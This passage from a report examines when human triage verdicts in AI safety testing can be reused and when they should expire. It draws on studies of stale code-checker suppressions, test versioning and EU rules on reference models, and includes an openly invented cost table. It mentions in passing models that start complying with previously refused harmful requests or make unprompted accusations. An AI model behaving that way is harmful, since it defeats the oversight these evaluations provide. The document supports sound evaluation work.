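If all three conditions hold, the system writes a new record that points to the original decision. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. A reused decision cannot serve as the source for another reuse, so every record leads back to a person's decision or to an automation rule that the policy allows.

Under the policy condition, the team would reopen the "false alarm" verdict on the candy-factory email once it banned unprompted accusations. The authority condition matters more in specialised areas. A team might decide that only a biologist can clear a response about pathogens, and earlier verdicts by general reviewers would then no longer be enough.

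The context condition is the hardest to apply. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed three public collections of human decisions, each with a different kind of key. The disagreement rates below, calculated from their totals, show how often the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision.

| Decisions about | What the key contains | Reviews avoided | Disagreement among avoided reviews |
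|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by AI agents | The change itself, the repository and the results of automatic checks | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Machine translations | The source text and the two languages | 16.8% | 32% |
| Writing suggestions | The preceding text and the prompt template | 72.0% | 38% |

The code key includes the work the reviewer judged, so it almost never matches. The other two keys leave out the translation or suggestion and match far more often, but about a third of the reused decisions disagree with the person's own. A safety team has the same choice. A key that includes the model's full response would save almost no work on a new version, while a key that contains only the probe would allow stale verdicts to be reused.

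Some of the disagreement in these rates would remain even if the work were identical, so they should not be read as stale rates. Writers accept or reject suggestions partly by taste, and two people can reasonably differ over whether a translation needs editing. The three collections also differ in how often the same situation comes up. The replay did not test the authority condition on real data because the public records contain no proof of the reviewers' credentials.

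Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested rules that skip review for a whole class of cases, much as a verdict attached to a type of flag would. One rule let short translations through if they came from a low-risk field and passed terminology and structure checks, but people had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases it let through. A rule for code changes that touched only documentation did far better. Combined with exact matching, it avoided 8.5% of the reviews, and people had decided differently in about 1% of the avoided cases. The documentation rule could rely on a list of permitted files, whereas the translation checks could not detect awkward phrasing.

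A key between the two extremes might work for triage. For the candy folder, it could contain the versions of the standard and the grader, the reason for the flag, and a short description of what the model did, such as "sent an email, to the manager, about a possible labelling problem". This key would match a differently worded email to the same manager but not a letter to a newspaper. It would also match an email that contained an employee's phone number, unless the team had thought to include personal data in the description. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it safe to reuse a decision only if the key contains everything relevant to that decision or another check covers what the key leaves out. A program would also have to write the descriptions, and its mistakes would be another source of stale verdicts.

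### Reuse when the reviewed object stays the same

Reuse can work very well when the thing people judged does not change. *PseuDRAGON* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper, studied staff at a Korean financial institution who decide which database columns identify a person and so need disguising. The same column names recur in many tables. Of 92 columns in nine tables, the paper's system could label 75 by looking up decisions about columns with the same name in other groups of tables. Rules learned from parts of the names raised this to 83, and none of the reused labels was wrong.

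The result depends on each name having the same meaning wherever it appears, as a customer identifier does in every table. In safety testing, a verdict on a saved response comes closer to meeting this condition than a verdict on a probe does.

Even here, general rules caused errors when they rested on few examples. With only a quarter of the human decisions available, the system sometimes learned that names beginning with "WD_", for withdrawal, were harmless, and in 2 of 20 trials it then mislabelled two columns of withdrawal account numbers. When Hong and colleagues stopped such rules from clearing names that nobody had reviewed, the extra misses disappeared, but the average number of reused labels fell from about 62 to 51. A safety team could impose the same restriction by never using verdicts on similar probes to clear a new one.

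They also tested the effect of a wrong stored decision by reversing one decision at a time, in 368 positions. Without a check for conflicting decisions, the version that consulted past decisions before its rules made new errors in 208 of these cases. When the system sent columns with conflicting decisions back to the language model for a fresh label, errors remained in only two cases. Both involved a name with a single stored decision, so there was no other decision to conflict with it. Most frozen triage verdicts also have no second decision to compare against, because one reviewer judged each response once.

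Withdrawing a wrong decision did not always remove the errors it caused, because the system could keep rules it had learned from that decision. The errors disappeared only after the system rebuilt its rules from the remaining decisions. Similarly, a safety team that withdraws a verdict on one probe needs to find any broader verdicts that relied on it.

### Suppressed warnings that outlive their reason

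Software developers have kept files of dismissed warnings for decades. A code checker warns about likely mistakes in a program, and a developer can silence a warning from then on by adding a comment called a suppression. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,873 suppressions in ten popular Python projects and found that 952 (50.8%) no longer silenced anything, usually without anyone noticing.

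The 50.8% counts suppressions that silence nothing, so it does not measure how many verdicts have gone stale. Such a suppression is like a stored verdict whose flag has stopped appearing, which does no harm while the flag stays away. The greater danger is that an old suppression will hide a new warning. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 (3.8%) in which an old suppression later hid additional warnings, at least 184 in all. Six of those suppressions had hidden nothing for a time before doing so. The count is probably too low, since the method detected only increases in the number of hidden warnings and would miss a new warning that replaced an old one. However, nobody checked how many of the hidden warnings pointed to real faults.

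Suppressions covering a whole file accounted for 34 of the 59 cases, though they made up only 6% of the suppressions in the latest code, while the 55% that covered a single line accounted for 4. The case counts and the percentages cover somewhat different periods. In one project, a file-wide suppression that originally silenced three warnings later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. For triage, this is a reason to prefer a verdict on one probe to a verdict on a type of flag.

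In 36 of the 59 cases, one developer edited the file when the suppression appeared and a different one edited it when the suppression hid the new warnings. The later developer may not have known about the suppression. A safety report could avoid this problem by stating how many flags a reviewer read for this release and how many the team closed with older verdicts.

The reason for dismissing a warning affects how long the dismissal remains valid. Of 206 suppressed Python warnings, Hu and colleagues attributed 63 to checker mistakes and 100 to developers who understood the warning but chose not to act, often because they preferred their own coding style. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) likewise found that false positives accounted for a minor share of suppressions. A choice not to act can become wrong when priorities change, even if the code and the checker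 stay the same. The same applies to a triage verdict of "acceptable", and a team that stores it as "false alarm" loses the record that it depended on priorities.

Some tools now look for suppressions that no longer silence anything. OpenJDK, the project behind the open-source version of Java, warns in a proposal that an old suppression can hide new bugs that fall within its scope. In *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, Cobbs (2025) submitted code that would make the Java compiler report suppressions that silence nothing. *Redundant suppression* describes a similar check in JetBrains' programming tools. Pylint, the checker in the Python study, also has such a check, but it is off by default.

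These checks find a suppression only while it is idle, because it looks useful again once it hides a new warning. A safety team could likewise archive a verdict as soon as its flag fails to appear. If the candy flag disappears with version 3 and returns with version 4, a reviewer would then read the new response. The drawback is that reviewers would sometimes have to reread flags that come and go by chance.

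Other tools set aside large numbers of warnings at once. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes how a team adopting the company's code checker can keep all existing warnings out of new reports and return to them later. Those warnings may not have been reviewed, so their suppression shows only that they are old. A safety team that marks old flags as "known" needs to keep them separate from flags that a reviewer has cleared.

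### Version numbers for safety tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute helps maintain Inspect Evals, an open library of more than 200 test tasks. The library's *Task Versioning* gives every task a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change means that new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently. The library's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that anyone who ignores these numbers could credit a model with an improvement that came from a change to the test. The project also logs changes under its *Versioning and Changelog Policy*.

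A triage team could store the task number with each verdict and reopen the verdict when the number changes. This would catch a rewritten probe or a new scoring method in time, but not a change in the model, because the number describes only the test. A new number also doesn't make every verdict wrong. If the maintainers correct a scoring error that affected ten probes, reopening a thousand verdicts would waste most of the work, so the team would also need to read the log.

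Laboratories also retire whole tests, as OpenAI did with its saturated coding test, and then no longer have to decide whether to reuse verdicts on those probes. When a safety test is retired, however, nobody will see if a later model starts failing one of its probes again. Keeping past failures in a small regression suite avoids this, but someone has to reread the flags they raise.

### When European rules allow reliance on an earlier model

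The European Union has set out when a developer may rely on its assessment of another model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. It covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control.

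A developer must assess these risks fully before releasing a model, but need not repeat parts of that model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It can also do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works. Three conditions then apply to the new model for each type of risk:

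- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of capability, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

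The version of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the tests to cover general capabilities and those relevant to the particular risk. Both versions require a safety margin for measurement error.

A model that meets the conditions does not need independent external evaluation, and its developer can skip some later reporting. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company shows that the largest, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less to do for those two.

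The exemption therefore suits a smaller sibling better than a successor. A new flagship model usually scores higher than the last one, so it would normally fail the capability condition. That is sensible for verdicts such as "harmless because useless". But capability tests would not reveal that an equally capable update had started complying with requests it used to refuse. Only the condition about known differences covers such a change, and the developer has to look for the change to know about it.

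The chapter also lists developments that require an updated assessment, including further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and evidence that the original tests were poor guides to real behaviour. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send a new report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe. Zhou notes that in regulated fields such as healthcare, a significant change in an AI feature's behaviour may require a new assessment or even notice to the regulator.

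If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the assessments it had skipped. A verdict based on that model can therefore stay in force during that time. That may be tolerable for paperwork about a small model, but six months would be a long time to leave a known problem in a file of triage verdicts.

These rules apply to assessments of whole models and neither permit nor forbid reusing a verdict on a single probe. A developer that relied heavily on old verdicts would still have to meet the chapter's general requirement for rigorous evaluations, which could include blind review and reporting how often reviewers agree.

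### When a verdict should expire

A team can let verdicts expire after a fixed time, at every release, or when the model's response changes, or it can reread a random sample. The invented test of 1,000 probes roughly illustrates the trade-offs. At each release, 2% of the safe probes become unsafe and the developer fixes 40% of the unsafe ones. Releases come every two months, and the team has just reviewed every verdict.

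The comparison assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. For expiry by changed response, it also assumes that a program compares each new response with the one a reviewer last read. The program detects 80% of the changes that matter and wrongly reopens 10% of the other cases. Both rates are invented.

| Policy | Human readings over three releases | Failures still on file as safe after each release |
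|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 0 | 19, 30, 36 |
| Random re-review of 100 verdicts per release | 300 | 17, 26, 31 |
| Expiry when the response changes in substance | about 380 | 4, 6, 7 |
| Expiry after six months | 1,000 | 19, 30, 0 |
| Expiry at every release | 3,000 | 0, 0, 0 |

Expiry by date is the easiest method to run. Hu and colleagues suggest something similar for code, with tools that bring back suppressed warnings after a certain time. But models do not change on a timetable. In the example, two releases go out with 19 and then 30 hidden failures before anyone rereads the file. In the Python projects, the gap between adding a suppression and hiding a new warning averaged 231 days but ranged from 0 to 1,491, so no single time limit would have suited them all. An expiry date is more useful as a backstop, so that someone eventually rereads verdicts that nothing else has reopened.

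Expiring every verdict at each release catches the most changes, but it gives up the labour saving that freezing was meant to provide. It can still miss changes that a provider makes between releases. The extra reading is easier to justify for a small group of probes where a missed failure would be very serious. If 100 of the 1,000 probes concern biological weapons, rereading only those would take 300 readings over the three releases.

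Expiry by changed response looks efficient in the table only because of the assumed comparison program. If that program compares exact wording, nearly every case reopens and the team has to do close to 3,000 readings. If it compares only whether the model refused, it will miss the village-fair ticket program that starts to work. Even a good comparison can't detect a new standard or a mistake in the original verdict, because neither changes the response. Since no known signal reliably predicts which items will flip, the comparison program has to examine every new response.

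Re-reviewing a random 100 of 1,000 verdicts finds only about a tenth of the stale ones. But it can find every kind of error, including original mistakes and unrecorded changes in the standard, as long as the reviewers work blind and use the current rules. It also lets the team estimate its own stale rate, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

The policies work better together. A team could reopen verdicts by category when the standard changes, reread the most dangerous probes at every release and use a comparison program for the others. It could then draw its random sample from the verdicts the program did not reopen. In the example, about 8 of those roughly 870 verdicts are stale after the first release, so a sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of including at least one. If the program had missed all 39 stale verdicts, the same sample would contain about four.
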